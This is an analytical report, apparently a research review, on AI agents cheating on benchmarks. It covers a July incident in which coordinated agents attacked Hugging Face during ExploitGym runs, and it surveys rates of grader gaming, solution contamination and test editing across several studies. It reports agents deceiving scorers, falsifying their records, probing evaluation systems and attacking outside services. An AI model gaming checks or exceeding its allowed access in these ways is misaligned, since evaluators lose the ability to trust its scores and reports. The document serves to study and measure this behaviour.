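The files the agents took would probably have been poor answers. CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce a known flaw, so its solutions are inputs that trigger flaws. In ExploitGym, the agent is given such an input at the start and must turn it into a working attack. A CyberGym archive might still contain something useful, such as the fix for a flaw, which ExploitGym normally withholds. It would be unlikely to contain finished attacks, since even ExploitGym does not have a full set of them.

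This counts only a little against the first explanation, because the agents did not plan that carefully. Wijk and colleagues found that many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them. A few hundred other agents were already working on it, and these agents joined in case something interesting turned up. Such an agent might well copy a file of answers it did not need.

### How far to trust the investigation

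The case for the second explanation comes almost entirely from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 30 and August 16. They took considerable care to describe the weaknesses of their own work.

A shortage of data is no longer the main problem. After the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and realized that most of the attack's activity was missing from them. OpenAI then supplied many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the channel to the exact action that sent them, and nearly all the rest to a likely sender.

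A bigger concern is that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis of those transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. Sol made mistakes that the investigators caught late, and they expect that others remain. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

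Neither fault seems likely to favor the scorer over stolen solutions, since neither motive is more flattering. Simple errors are a more likely problem. The investigators did not have time to check the motive classifications in detail, and the category "solutions or records of other runs" combines two things that must be separated to settle the dispute. An agent that wanted old transcripts to learn about the scorer could easily have been put in that category.

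The sample is also limited because all 100 agents joined several hours after the first successful break-in, when the attack was already the main project on the channel. Their reasons explain why later agents joined, but are weaker evidence of why the first few broke in.

A chain of thought may not show why a model acts, but these agents probably did not write theirs to fool the scorer. The investigators searched for agents that did and found none. Some agents did falsify parts of their own records, in at least 96 transcripts, but every case that the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

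OpenAI set many of the investigation's limits. It agreed with the investigators on seven questions and chose the period to be covered, which ended on July 13. The agreement did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' text, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the rest are paraphrased. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used free computing credit that they value at about $400,000. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of the wording.

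An experiment could have shown more than further reading about whether the agents attacked Hugging Face out of concern about the judge. If they did, agents told there was no judge should just submit their flags. The investigators could not test this on the main model because OpenAI had already restricted access to it.

### Can both accounts be right?

The two explanations are partly compatible. Everyone agrees that the agents wanted to pass ExploitGym without using the specified flaw, and that they went to Hugging Face for useful information. If "solution" means anything that gets an agent a pass, OpenAI's first account is correct. The records of earlier runs fit both explanations, because one file might contain a successful attack and also show how the scorer had judged it. Hugging Face would have seen the same download whether the agents wanted the attack or the scoring information.

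OpenAI said its agents were searching for answers, but according to Wijk and colleagues, most of them already had a flag for every task and held back from using it. Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence. The reconstructed flags, the warnings to newcomers and the experiments on the scorer all date from before the break-in, and none depends on the hurried classification of motives. OpenAI's claim that all the evidence pointed to a search for solutions was too strong, but understandable, since OpenAI made it one day after linking its agents to the attack.

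OpenAI's reasons for keeping this explanation are less clear. It published its technical report on August 26, the same day the outside investigation came out, and had already seen several drafts of that investigation. OpenAI still wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and cited Hugging Face as an example of an attempt to steal solutions. Elsewhere in the report, it described agents that tried to deceive the scorer, so it had the information it needed to give the other explanation.

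In CAISI's terms, the attack was an attempt at solution contamination if OpenAI's explanation is right, and mainly preparation for grader gaming if the investigators' explanation is right. The difference matters for preventing a repeat. In the second case, better protection for the solutions would have done little about the agents' main motive, because from the night of July 8 they could produce any flag they liked.

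## How common is this in ordinary benchmark runs?

The BrowseComp and ExploitGym cases came from long runs on very hard tasks. Evaluators who searched more routine runs for cheating report rates from 0.1% of runs on one coding benchmark to 63% of one model's passes on another.

### CAISI's old logs

CAISI's review is a useful starting point because nobody had designed the runs to study cheating. A language model searched the old transcripts, and researchers checked every successful case by hand. Hamin and Edelman report that agents passed because of solution contamination in 0.3% of logs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Agents passed by gaming the grader in another 0.2% of logs on SWE-bench Verified and in 4.8% on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where agents attack servers through known security flaws.

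The smaller figures are based on very few cases. Five models each tried 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. According to NIST, OpenAI's o3 looked up newer code in two of those runs, and o4-mini passed the tests with bad fixes in five. The other three models had no cases. o4-mini's rate of grader gaming was therefore 1%, five times the published average. On Cybench, GPT-5 had three cases, o3 had one, and no other model had any.

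The 4.8% reflects weak spots in a small benchmark. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench has only 15 tasks, and NIST singles out three in which several models exploited the same loopholes. If those three accounted for every case, and each task had the same number of runs, the rate on them would be 24%. In one task, an agent was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang. GPT-4o overloaded the server instead, and the scorer passed it because the server had stopped responding.

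All four rates are lower bounds, because checking by hand removes false alarms but can't recover cases the search missed. The rates also describe models from 2025 and earlier.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that NIST lists for Cybench tried at least once to guess a flag without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts. None guessed right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited the tests in at least one run. The edits did not raise their scores, because the scorer restores the original tests before marking.

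### Counting attempts

AISI counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. It used an automated monitor to read transcripts from its hacking tests, in which an agent must find a flag while staying within the task's stated limits. The analysis covered 475 runs for each of five models, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The agents searched for solutions online, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software for answers.

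With 475 runs per model, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, though probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods substantially affect the behavior. Five models from two developers are limited evidence for that conclusion, but the results count against a simple rule that stronger models cheat more.

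The institute's staff read transcripts by hand before they publish a result, and as far as they know, no model has cheated without being caught in the results they have reported. These figures therefore don't mean that a tenth of the institute's scores are false. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so these rates are also lower bounds.

A percentage also doesn't show how serious an attempt was. In the worst case that AISI describes, staff had misconfigured a task so that no agent could solve it. The agent wrote a program and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert. It did no damage and leaked nothing, but the institute thinks it could have worked against less secure systems. In ExploitGym, agents facing impossible tasks similarly used somebody else's service as a base.

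Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, studied much longer tasks, such as rebuilding a large program in another programming language. They ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each of 20 tasks, for a total of 1,300 runs averaging 27.2 million tokens each. They used a language model to help rate each transcript for suspicious actions. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut, such as reading a solution file or probing the scorer. In 10.2% of runs (132), it submitted work containing a deliberate way around the scorer.

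The benchmark's checks caught all 132, so none passed. However, the audit could only find shortcuts that left a trace, and both the audit and the scorer could have missed any that didn't.

Most of the 132 came from two models. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its 200 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in one run (0.5%).

### Search agents that find the answers

An agent that searches the web can also come across an answer without looking for it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often this happened to three Perplexity search agents on three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be very hard; SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face.

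| Question set | Runs per agent | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA (each question asked four times) | 1,792 | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

The agents scored higher on the contaminated questions than on the rest of Humanity's Last Exam, by more than 10 points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. To check whether those questions were just easier, Han and colleagues asked them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

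That drop applies only to questions where the agent had found a copy on Hugging Face the first time. NIST omits this when it reports that blocking the site lowered the models' performance by about 15%, so the whole score seems to have fallen by that much. If the 15% means percentage points, Sonar Pro got about 13 fewer of its 84 contaminated questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, which lowers its score on all 2,500 questions by about half a percentage point.

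Half a point underestimates what leaks contribute, because copies also exist elsewhere. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower when Han and colleagues limited searches to pages from before the benchmark's release. Some of the later pages may have contained leaked questions, but others would have been ordinary sources.

The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link in this study. Han and colleagues suspect that some of these agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, we can't infer from the low rate what the models would do with a better tool.

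Wang and colleagues' medical study, which looked beyond Hugging Face, found much larger differences between benchmarks. Alibaba's agent retrieved both the question and the answer for 507 of 2,089 MedMCQA questions, or 24%. On MedXpertQA, a newer medical set, it did so for 23 of 2,450, or 0.9%. Both tests used the same agent and detection method, but people have had years to copy the older exam questions onto websites.

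The choice of agent matters at least as much. On MedQA, another old benchmark, Alibaba's agent retrieved both the question and its answer for 34 of 1,273 questions, under 3%. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

### Fixes in the repository's history

A coding benchmark's sandbox can contain the answers. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bugs that programmers have since fixed. The agent gets a copy of the software's repository, set back to just before the fix. The repository holds the code and a record of every change to it. According to NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered in 2025 that agents were finding later changes in that record. An agent could therefore read the fix without going online.

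CAISI then searched its own logs for the same behavior. It found runs in which Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes, but none in which a model had looked at the official fix for its task, so the leak added nothing to CAISI's rate.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history, but the problem kept appearing in related benchmarks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists SWE-Bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench as affected, and says OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, citing contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up successor to SWE-Bench Pro, cites separate 2025 and 2026 reports of the problem in the original. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Poolside writes that all four agent benchmarks it used exposed solutions, either in the repository history or through web search.

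The leak has had a large effect on SWE-Bench Pro runs by some newer models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and coding models. An AI auditor that couldn't see which runs had passed read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at the model's highest effort setting. The agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and in the repository history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

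Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The 63% and the 14-point fall measure different things. If 63% of the passes used a retrieved fix, those passes made up about 55 points of the original score. The model lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve fixes, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks itself. (This assumes that the restrictions did not affect the other tasks. They may have made some honest work harder too, which would make the true effect of the leak smaller.)

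Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it promotes a private benchmark as the better alternative. But the largest loss it reported was for its own model, which makes the figures harder to dismiss as marketing.

A second study found a larger drop than Cursor did for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Jain reports that the model lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro under the restrictions. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing only the later history lowered its score by 6.87 points, from 57.45% to 50.58%, and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.32 points. The two studies used different harnesses and instructions, which may explain the disagreement. In the second study, two of Alibaba's Qwen models that were told to inspect the history scored 17 and 21 points higher when the later history was available than when it was removed.

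The transcripts do not fully explain Opus 4.6's fall either. It opened the official fix in 4.67% of tasks, so even if it had passed all of those tasks only because of the fix, its score should have fallen by less than five points. Other later changes may have helped the model, or it may have seen the fix in a wider search of the history. Chance may also have contributed.

Poolside's result shows that the rate can be low when evaluators block access to the answers before testing. Poolside removed the later history from the affected benchmarks, then had a language model and human reviewers look for these particular ways of cheating. They found no significant cheating by Poolside's two models.

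### When the software brings the answers

Developers usually submit their own agents' results to public leaderboards, and some of those results were false because of the harness. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, has published an account of the cases its community found.

OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside the program of its agent, OB-1. The Terminal-Bench team removed the entry, and the company apologized publicly. OpenBlock had previously had to resubmit an OB-1 result because it had changed the benchmark's time limits, which it said it had not known was cheating. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, came with the folder of tests for each task. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its internal testing code. The team removed that entry too and invited the company to resubmit.

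A third agent, ForgeCode, is harder to classify. It begins each task by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the web and put it in that file. The team changed the scores of those runs to zero, its standard penalty when an agent finds a solution online.

These cases don't show how common the behavior is, because people found them by noticing suspicious entries rather than by reviewing every submission. When the harness supplied the answers, a false score is also poor evidence that the model went looking for them.

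### Why there is no average rate

Averaging the figures would combine shares of different things.

| Source | Benchmark | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified | Runs that passed through contamination | 0.1% |
| Hamin and Edelman | CVE-Bench | Runs that passed through grader gaming | 4.8% |
| Han and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam | Questions for which the agent retrieved a copy | About 3.4% |
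| Wang and colleagues | MedMCQA | Questions for which the agent retrieved the answer | 24% |
| AISI | Its own hacking tests | Runs with an attempt | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Desai and colleagues | SWE-Marathon | Runs with a submitted shortcut | 10.2% |
| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro | Passes that used a retrieved fix | 63% |

Even if every evaluator had counted the same thing, the agents would still have had different opportunities to find the answers. An agent can copy a fix only if the fix is in its sandbox or reachable over its network. Budgets also varied, from those for an ordinary attempt at one software bug to the hours that Desai and colleagues allowed for each task.

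*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 took them most often, in 76.1% of runs, and Kimi K2.5 least often, in 20.8%. These rates measure how often models take an available shortcut, not how often ordinary benchmarks contain one. *CheatBench* (2026), which also plants shortcuts, warns that a low score shows only that the agent did not take the ones it was given.

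Reported rates also depend on what each study counts. Han and colleagues counted a contaminated question even if the agent had come across the copy by accident. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt only if the agent acts and its commands themselves show the purpose. This excludes an agent that only reasons about cheating but includes one that tries it and then undoes it. Searches for the benchmark go into a separate category, so under these rules the 16 failed searches for BrowseComp's answers might not have appeared in the main rate.

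Some evaluators also searched more thoroughly than others, and an evaluator with a better detector will report more cheating from the same transcripts. Han and colleagues matched text from a single website. Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge pages from any site, and on one benchmark it found 83% of the answer leaks that humans had labeled.

Comparing models is safer within one study than across several, but a ranking from one study may not hold in another. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 submitted shortcuts about 50 times as often as Claude Opus 4.7. In AISI's tests, the attempt rates were closer, at 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Opus 4.7. When Jain restricted access on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bugs in several programming languages, Opus 4.7's score fell slightly more than GPT-5.5's at the highest settings tested (4.3 points against 3.4).

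### A low rate can still spoil the hardest tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, ten of them much harder than the rest. Without cheating, an agent passes 140 of the easier tasks and one of the hard ones, for a score of 70.5%. It then passes four more hard tasks by cheating. Cheating on 2% of the tasks raises the overall score by only two points, to 72.5%, but it raises the pass rate on the hard tasks from 10% to 50%, which badly overstates the agent's ability to do them.

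This matters for measurements that depend mainly on the hardest tasks. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness, so the rate was not low. The cheating affected the long tasks in the same way as in the invented example, but the effect was larger.

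| How METR treated cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Excluding the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. To judge whether the model was far ahead of its rivals, it relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

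## Why do larger budgets and harder tasks make it more likely?

Agents tend to cheat most on the hardest tasks, and the July incident is the clearest example. OpenAI reviewed its ExploitGym results and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of those that agents discussed on their shared channel.

The remaining 7% of the discussed tasks came from the 700 that some model had solved. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one (93% ÷ 198 compared with 7% ÷ 700). If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most 213 tasks, of which at most 15 were among the 700.

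OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the channel at higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons. The agents' limits varied, and some were far above those in OpenAI's public products.

The BrowseComp results are weaker evidence of the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 reached unintended solutions on 3 questions (0.24%) with a single agent and 11 (0.87%) with several. If the two set-ups were equally prone to them, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The two rates may also not be comparable, and the set-ups differed in more than their budgets.

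### A model of leftover time

A simple model shows how budget and difficulty could work together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an agent works until it either solves its task honestly or finds a route to the answer that skips the work. Honest success arrives at a steady rate of s per million tokens, and a route arrives at a steady rate of k. The chance that neither has arrived after T million tokens is e^(−(s + k)T). Whenever the first of the two does arrive, the chance that it is the route is k/(s + k). The chance that the agent finds the route first, within a budget of T, is therefore:

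k/(s + k) × (1 − e^(−(s + k)T))

Let k be 0.01, which means one route per 100 million tokens on average. The table gives the chance that the route comes first.

| Task | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 40 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable (s = 0.5) | 0.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard (s = 0.05) | 1.0% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Impossible (s = 0) | 1.0% | 9.5% | 33.0% |

With a budget of 1 million tokens, the difficulty of the task makes almost no difference. On the solvable task, the chance that the agent finds a route to the answer key never exceeds 2% at any budget, because the agent nearly always finishes honestly first. On the impossible task, the agent stops only when it finds a route or runs out of budget, so the chance keeps rising as the budget grows. In this model, the risk comes from the time the agent has left after honest work stops helping, so it requires both a hard task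 and a large budget.

Sharing findings has the same effect as a larger budget. Suppose a hundred agents have impossible tasks and 1 million tokens each. If they work alone, about one of them will find a route to the answer key. If they share what they find, and a route for one task works for all, they have a combined budget of 100 million tokens and a 63% chance of finding a route, which all of them can then use.

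In the ExploitGym channel, agents shared a method for reconstructing flags that worked for every task. But a hundred copies of one model are less useful than a hundred independent searches, because the copies tend to try the same things. The agent that coordinated much of the work noted "too many duplicate efforts" in its reasoning.

Sharing also gave agents a use for nearly spent budgets. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents persuaded others with little budget left to run the group's riskier experiments.

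The model does not fully account for the ExploitGym figures. At 40 million tokens, its impossible task is about 17 times as likely as its solvable task to end with the agent finding a way round it, compared with the 47 times calculated from OpenAI's data. The two ratios measure different things, since OpenAI's is based on agents discussing a task and the model's on agents finding a way round it. Some other values of s and k would also raise the model's ratio. Agents with hopeless tasks may also have searched harder for a way round, which the model does not allow for.

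### How many ExploitGym tasks are impossible?

Wijk and colleagues report the benchmark creators' estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which would mean about 270 to 360 tasks. The estimate seems to come from an email exchange with the blogger who wrote *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, in which the creators said they thought 60% to 70% of the tasks were solvable with the target programs' usual defenses switched off.

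OpenAI's count of 198 unsolved tasks looks too low next to this. Models should fail every impossible task and some possible ones, so unsolved tasks should outnumber impossible ones. If the creators are right, at least 70 impossible tasks have been counted as solved.

The most likely explanation is that the creators and OpenAI defined "solved" differently. The creators call a task impossible if the flaw named in the instructions cannot give an attacker control of the program. But OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the agent captured the flag, so an agent could get credit for an impossible task by attacking the same program through a different flaw. GPT-5.5 often captured flags this way in the creators' own tests.

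The creators' estimate could also be too high. All the models in their paper together solved only 239 tasks, or 27%, so their 60% to 70% estimate relies on judgment about many tasks they had not seen anyone solve. The defenses cannot explain the gap, because switching them on would make more tasks impossible and widen it.

The 198 tasks are therefore better described as those for which no model has found a way to get a flag. If the creators are right, at least 70 other tasks yielded a flag but could not be solved as instructed, and the agents can have discussed only a few of these. This would suggest that agents turned to the channel mainly when they could not get a flag at all, and less often when they could get one only by breaking the instructions. The inference is tentative because it rests on an estimate that nobody has checked task by task.

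### Separating budget from difficulty

Agents use more tokens on hard tasks because they stop once they solve a task. If evaluators compare finished runs by token use, the long runs will contain more cheating even if extra tokens have no effect, because most of them are on hard tasks, where cheating is more likely. So the 40 million tokens used in Opus 4.6's longest BrowseComp run do not show that a large budget caused the decryption.

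Comparing runs by the limit the evaluators set is safer, as long as each limit covers the same tasks and models. OpenAI's comparison by reasoning effort is closer to this. But an agent that kept working for days also had more time to come across messages from other agents. That is a real effect of budget, but it would not occur in a test where the agents could not find each other.

Raising a limit affects only the runs that would have reached the old one. In the ExploitGym paper, the two-hour limit cut off 36% of GPT-5.5's runs and 24% of Claude Mythos Preview's. A longer limit would give extra time only to these runs, in which the agent has not yet succeeded. Even a perfect experiment would therefore include some selection, because larger budgets add time only to unfinished runs.

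Whether the extra time is useful depends on the agent. Wang and colleagues gave two agents six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first half hour and made almost no progress after that, while Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past two hours. In the model, s therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. Most of the six hours was leftover time for Opus 4.6, but much less of it was for Mythos Preview.

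### Experiments that make tasks harder

In its May 2026 frontier risk report, which Wijk and colleagues cite, METR found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. Other researchers have deliberately varied task difficulty, which makes it easier to tell whether difficulty causes this behavior.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data and searching logs. Each step had a standard and a hard version with the same shortcuts available. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the hard version. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An increase as small as Claude's could be chance, but chance is very unlikely to raise the rate for all 13 models.

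In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in three puzzles: Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. They hid the solution in a file, planted an exploitable bug in the game's code, and tested five models at five levels of difficulty. For most of the models, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination of model, puzzle and level had only ten runs, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single result.

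These two experiments suggest that harder tasks make cheating more likely, but they don't show that larger budgets do. Thaman's hard versions had tighter limits on time and memory, along with larger datasets and misleading extra files. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses. In both cases the agents cheated more under the tighter limits. This is consistent with the model if a tighter limit makes honest success less likely and leaves the shortcut as easy as before. Cutting a budget could therefore increase cheating if the agent no longer has enough to do the work properly.

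*Truthgate* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which alters coding tasks so that nobody can pass them legitimately. Any pass therefore means the agent cheated. Frontier models often pass, especially on the tasks taken from SWE-bench, so an impossible task does not reliably make an agent give up.

One machine-learning task in *BAITBENCH* uses data with no signal to learn from, so honest work should lead nowhere. If the model is right, this task should attract the most cheating, but agents took its shortcut in only 16.3% of runs. They took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs on a task where the same entities appeared in both the training and the test data, and in 72.5% on one with near-duplicate records. The comparison does not isolate the effect of difficulty, because the tasks also have different shortcuts, and the one in the no-signal task may be harder to notice or less tempting. It does show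 that the kind of shortcut available can matter more than how hopeless the honest work is.

### Experiments that give agents more to spend

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) contains the most direct test of reasoning effort on fixed tasks. The researchers put models in eight situations with an unintended way to score well. In one, a model has to summarize several articles, but the file for one is empty, and an invented summary will pass the check. The researchers limited some models' reasoning to 2,480 tokens in one condition and 16,000 in the other. For the rest, they used the developer's low and high reasoning settings.

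All six models gamed the tasks more often at high reasoning effort, with the largest increases among OpenAI's models. But the effect was weak. The error bars overlapped for three models, and every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one situation. The two Claude models tested without reasoning gamed the tasks at least as much as they did at high effort.

This experiment tests only part of the explanation. The unintended option was easy to find in most of these situations, so the models did not need a large budget to discover it. The results mainly show whether more thinking makes a model more willing to take a shortcut it has already seen. The larger limit of 16,000 tokens is also far below the millions of tokens in a long agent run.

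There is evidence that thinking reduces one factor, a model's willingness to cheat. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on realistic moral choices in which honesty had a downside. Reasoning before answering consistently made them more honest, across model sizes and several model families.

A larger budget can make an agent more likely to take a shortcut at some point, even if extra reasoning makes it less likely to do so at each decision, because a longer run involves more decisions. Suppose that extra reasoning halves the chance that an agent takes a given shortcut, but the longer run has ten times as many opportunities. If the chance each time is small, the agent is still about five times as likely to take at least one.

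Giving agents more steps doesn't reliably correct a false score. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features but not a second set that tested those features in combination. *SpecBench* treats the gap between the two scores as a measure of reward hacking. As agents took more steps, the typical gap never closed and the largest gaps often grew. The gap was also wider for bigger programs. Near the top of the range, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

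That measure also counts some honest failures as cheating. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs, which is a clear case of cheating. But an agent that builds every feature honestly and fails to make them work together gets the same kind of gap. *SpecBench* is therefore good evidence that a long run can end in a misleading score, but weaker evidence that the extra steps made agents cheat.

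Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two steps, became moderately more common up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first whose result the agent cannot check. If so, the type of work mattered more than the length of the run.

Raising the effort setting can change what an agent does as well as how long it works. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which does not study cheating, tests agents on improving the training of AI models. Moving from the lowest effort to the highest raised the median output from 11,000 tokens to 109,000, but the number of solutions the agent tested rose only from 4 to 16, so it made about 60% fewer attempts per token. The attempts also became more ambitious, with the share that changed the learning algorithm rising from 8% to 64%. A model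 with constant rates per token leaves out both changes. If the same happens when agents look for ways to cheat, high effort might lead to fewer attempts per token, but more ambitious ones.

### Agents that stop, refuse or change course

The rate model assumes that an agent keeps going until it succeeds or runs out of tokens. According to *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents given impossible tasks, this persistence can turn ordinary work into a search for a loophole once the agent has exhausted the legitimate route. The agent can also stop or report the problem at that point.

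Now suppose the agent can also give up, at a rate of 0.1 per million tokens, or after 10 million tokens on average. With a budget of 40 million tokens, its chance of finding a route to the answer key on the impossible task falls from 33% to 9%. But it also gives up on some tasks it could have done, so its chance of honestly completing the solvable task falls from 98% to 82%. To avoid this loss, the agent would have to be able to tell solvable tasks from impossible ones.

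The ExploitGym paper shows signs of this trade-off. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged that the flaw could not be exploited. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. It solved 7 tasks as instructed, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, and captured 2 flags that the judge rejected, compared with 21. Early stopping may not fully explain these gaps, since the models differ in other ways.

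Across models, average running time is a poor predictor of how often the judge rejects a model's flags. The judge rejected 17% of flags from GPT-5.4, which averaged 104 minutes per task, and 43% from GPT-5.5, which averaged 70 minutes. OpenAI's agents in July were among the more persistent, partly because of how OpenAI had trained them, and OpenAI found that they rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks.

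Refusals are a smaller omission. Wang and colleagues recorded 36 refusals from GPT-5.4 (4% of the tasks) and 23 from GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (under 3%). A refusal ends both the honest attempt and any search for a shortcut.

The model's least realistic assumption is that agents come across routes at random, at the same rate from the first token to the last. Real agents change their plans. In a few ExploitGym runs, the agent decided that the flaw it had been given was useless and began searching the program for different ones. Opus 4.6 began to look for its benchmark only after hundreds of failed searches. If k jumps when the agent stops expecting the honest route to work, that would help explain why unsolved tasks dominated the July channel.

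The change can also be gradual. The agent that started the channel was already probing the shared service for ways to cheat about seven hours before it asked other agents for help. By then it had concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the only output the flaw affected.

If this conclusion leads an agent to cheat, budget size matters less than whether the agent gets far enough to reach that conclusion. An agent that quickly spots a broken task could start looking for a workaround even on a small budget.

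Models can also cheat more often once a shortcut has worked. Roth and colleagues had five models play series of ten Wordle games and let them remember earlier games. Two models never cheated. The other three often played several games before they first opened the hidden answer, but after that they almost always cheated again. For those three, one long session with memory would probably produce more cheating than ten separate games, even if both used the same number of tokens.

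## How does training teach agents to keep looking for a way round?

The models that kept cheating at Wordle did so because they could remember earlier games, and that memory ends with the session. Reinforcement learning can make the habit permanent because it adjusts the model itself after each batch of attempts.

### What one lucky workaround teaches

In a common form of this training, the model tries the same task many times, and a scorer gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training program then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and the actions in the worse ones less likely. In a popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, each attempt gets this weight:

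(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a fault has made a task impossible and the model tries it 16 times. If all 16 attempts fail, no score differs from the average, so the model learns nothing. Then, in a later batch, the model searches for a long time in one attempt and happens to find a workaround that the scorer accepts. That attempt gets a weight of almost 4, compared with 1 for each passing attempt on an ordinary task where half the attempts pass. The model can therefore learn only the workaround from the impossible task, and the training signal for it is strong. In the next batch, the model uses the workaround in more attempts and earns the reward for them, which reinforces the workaround further.

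The reward applies to the whole attempt. A scorer that checks only the result can't distinguish the trick from the long search that led to it, so training strengthens both. The trick may work on only one task, but searching for tricks works wherever a task has a loophole. An attempt that stopped and reported a fault in the task would have scored 0, like any other failure.

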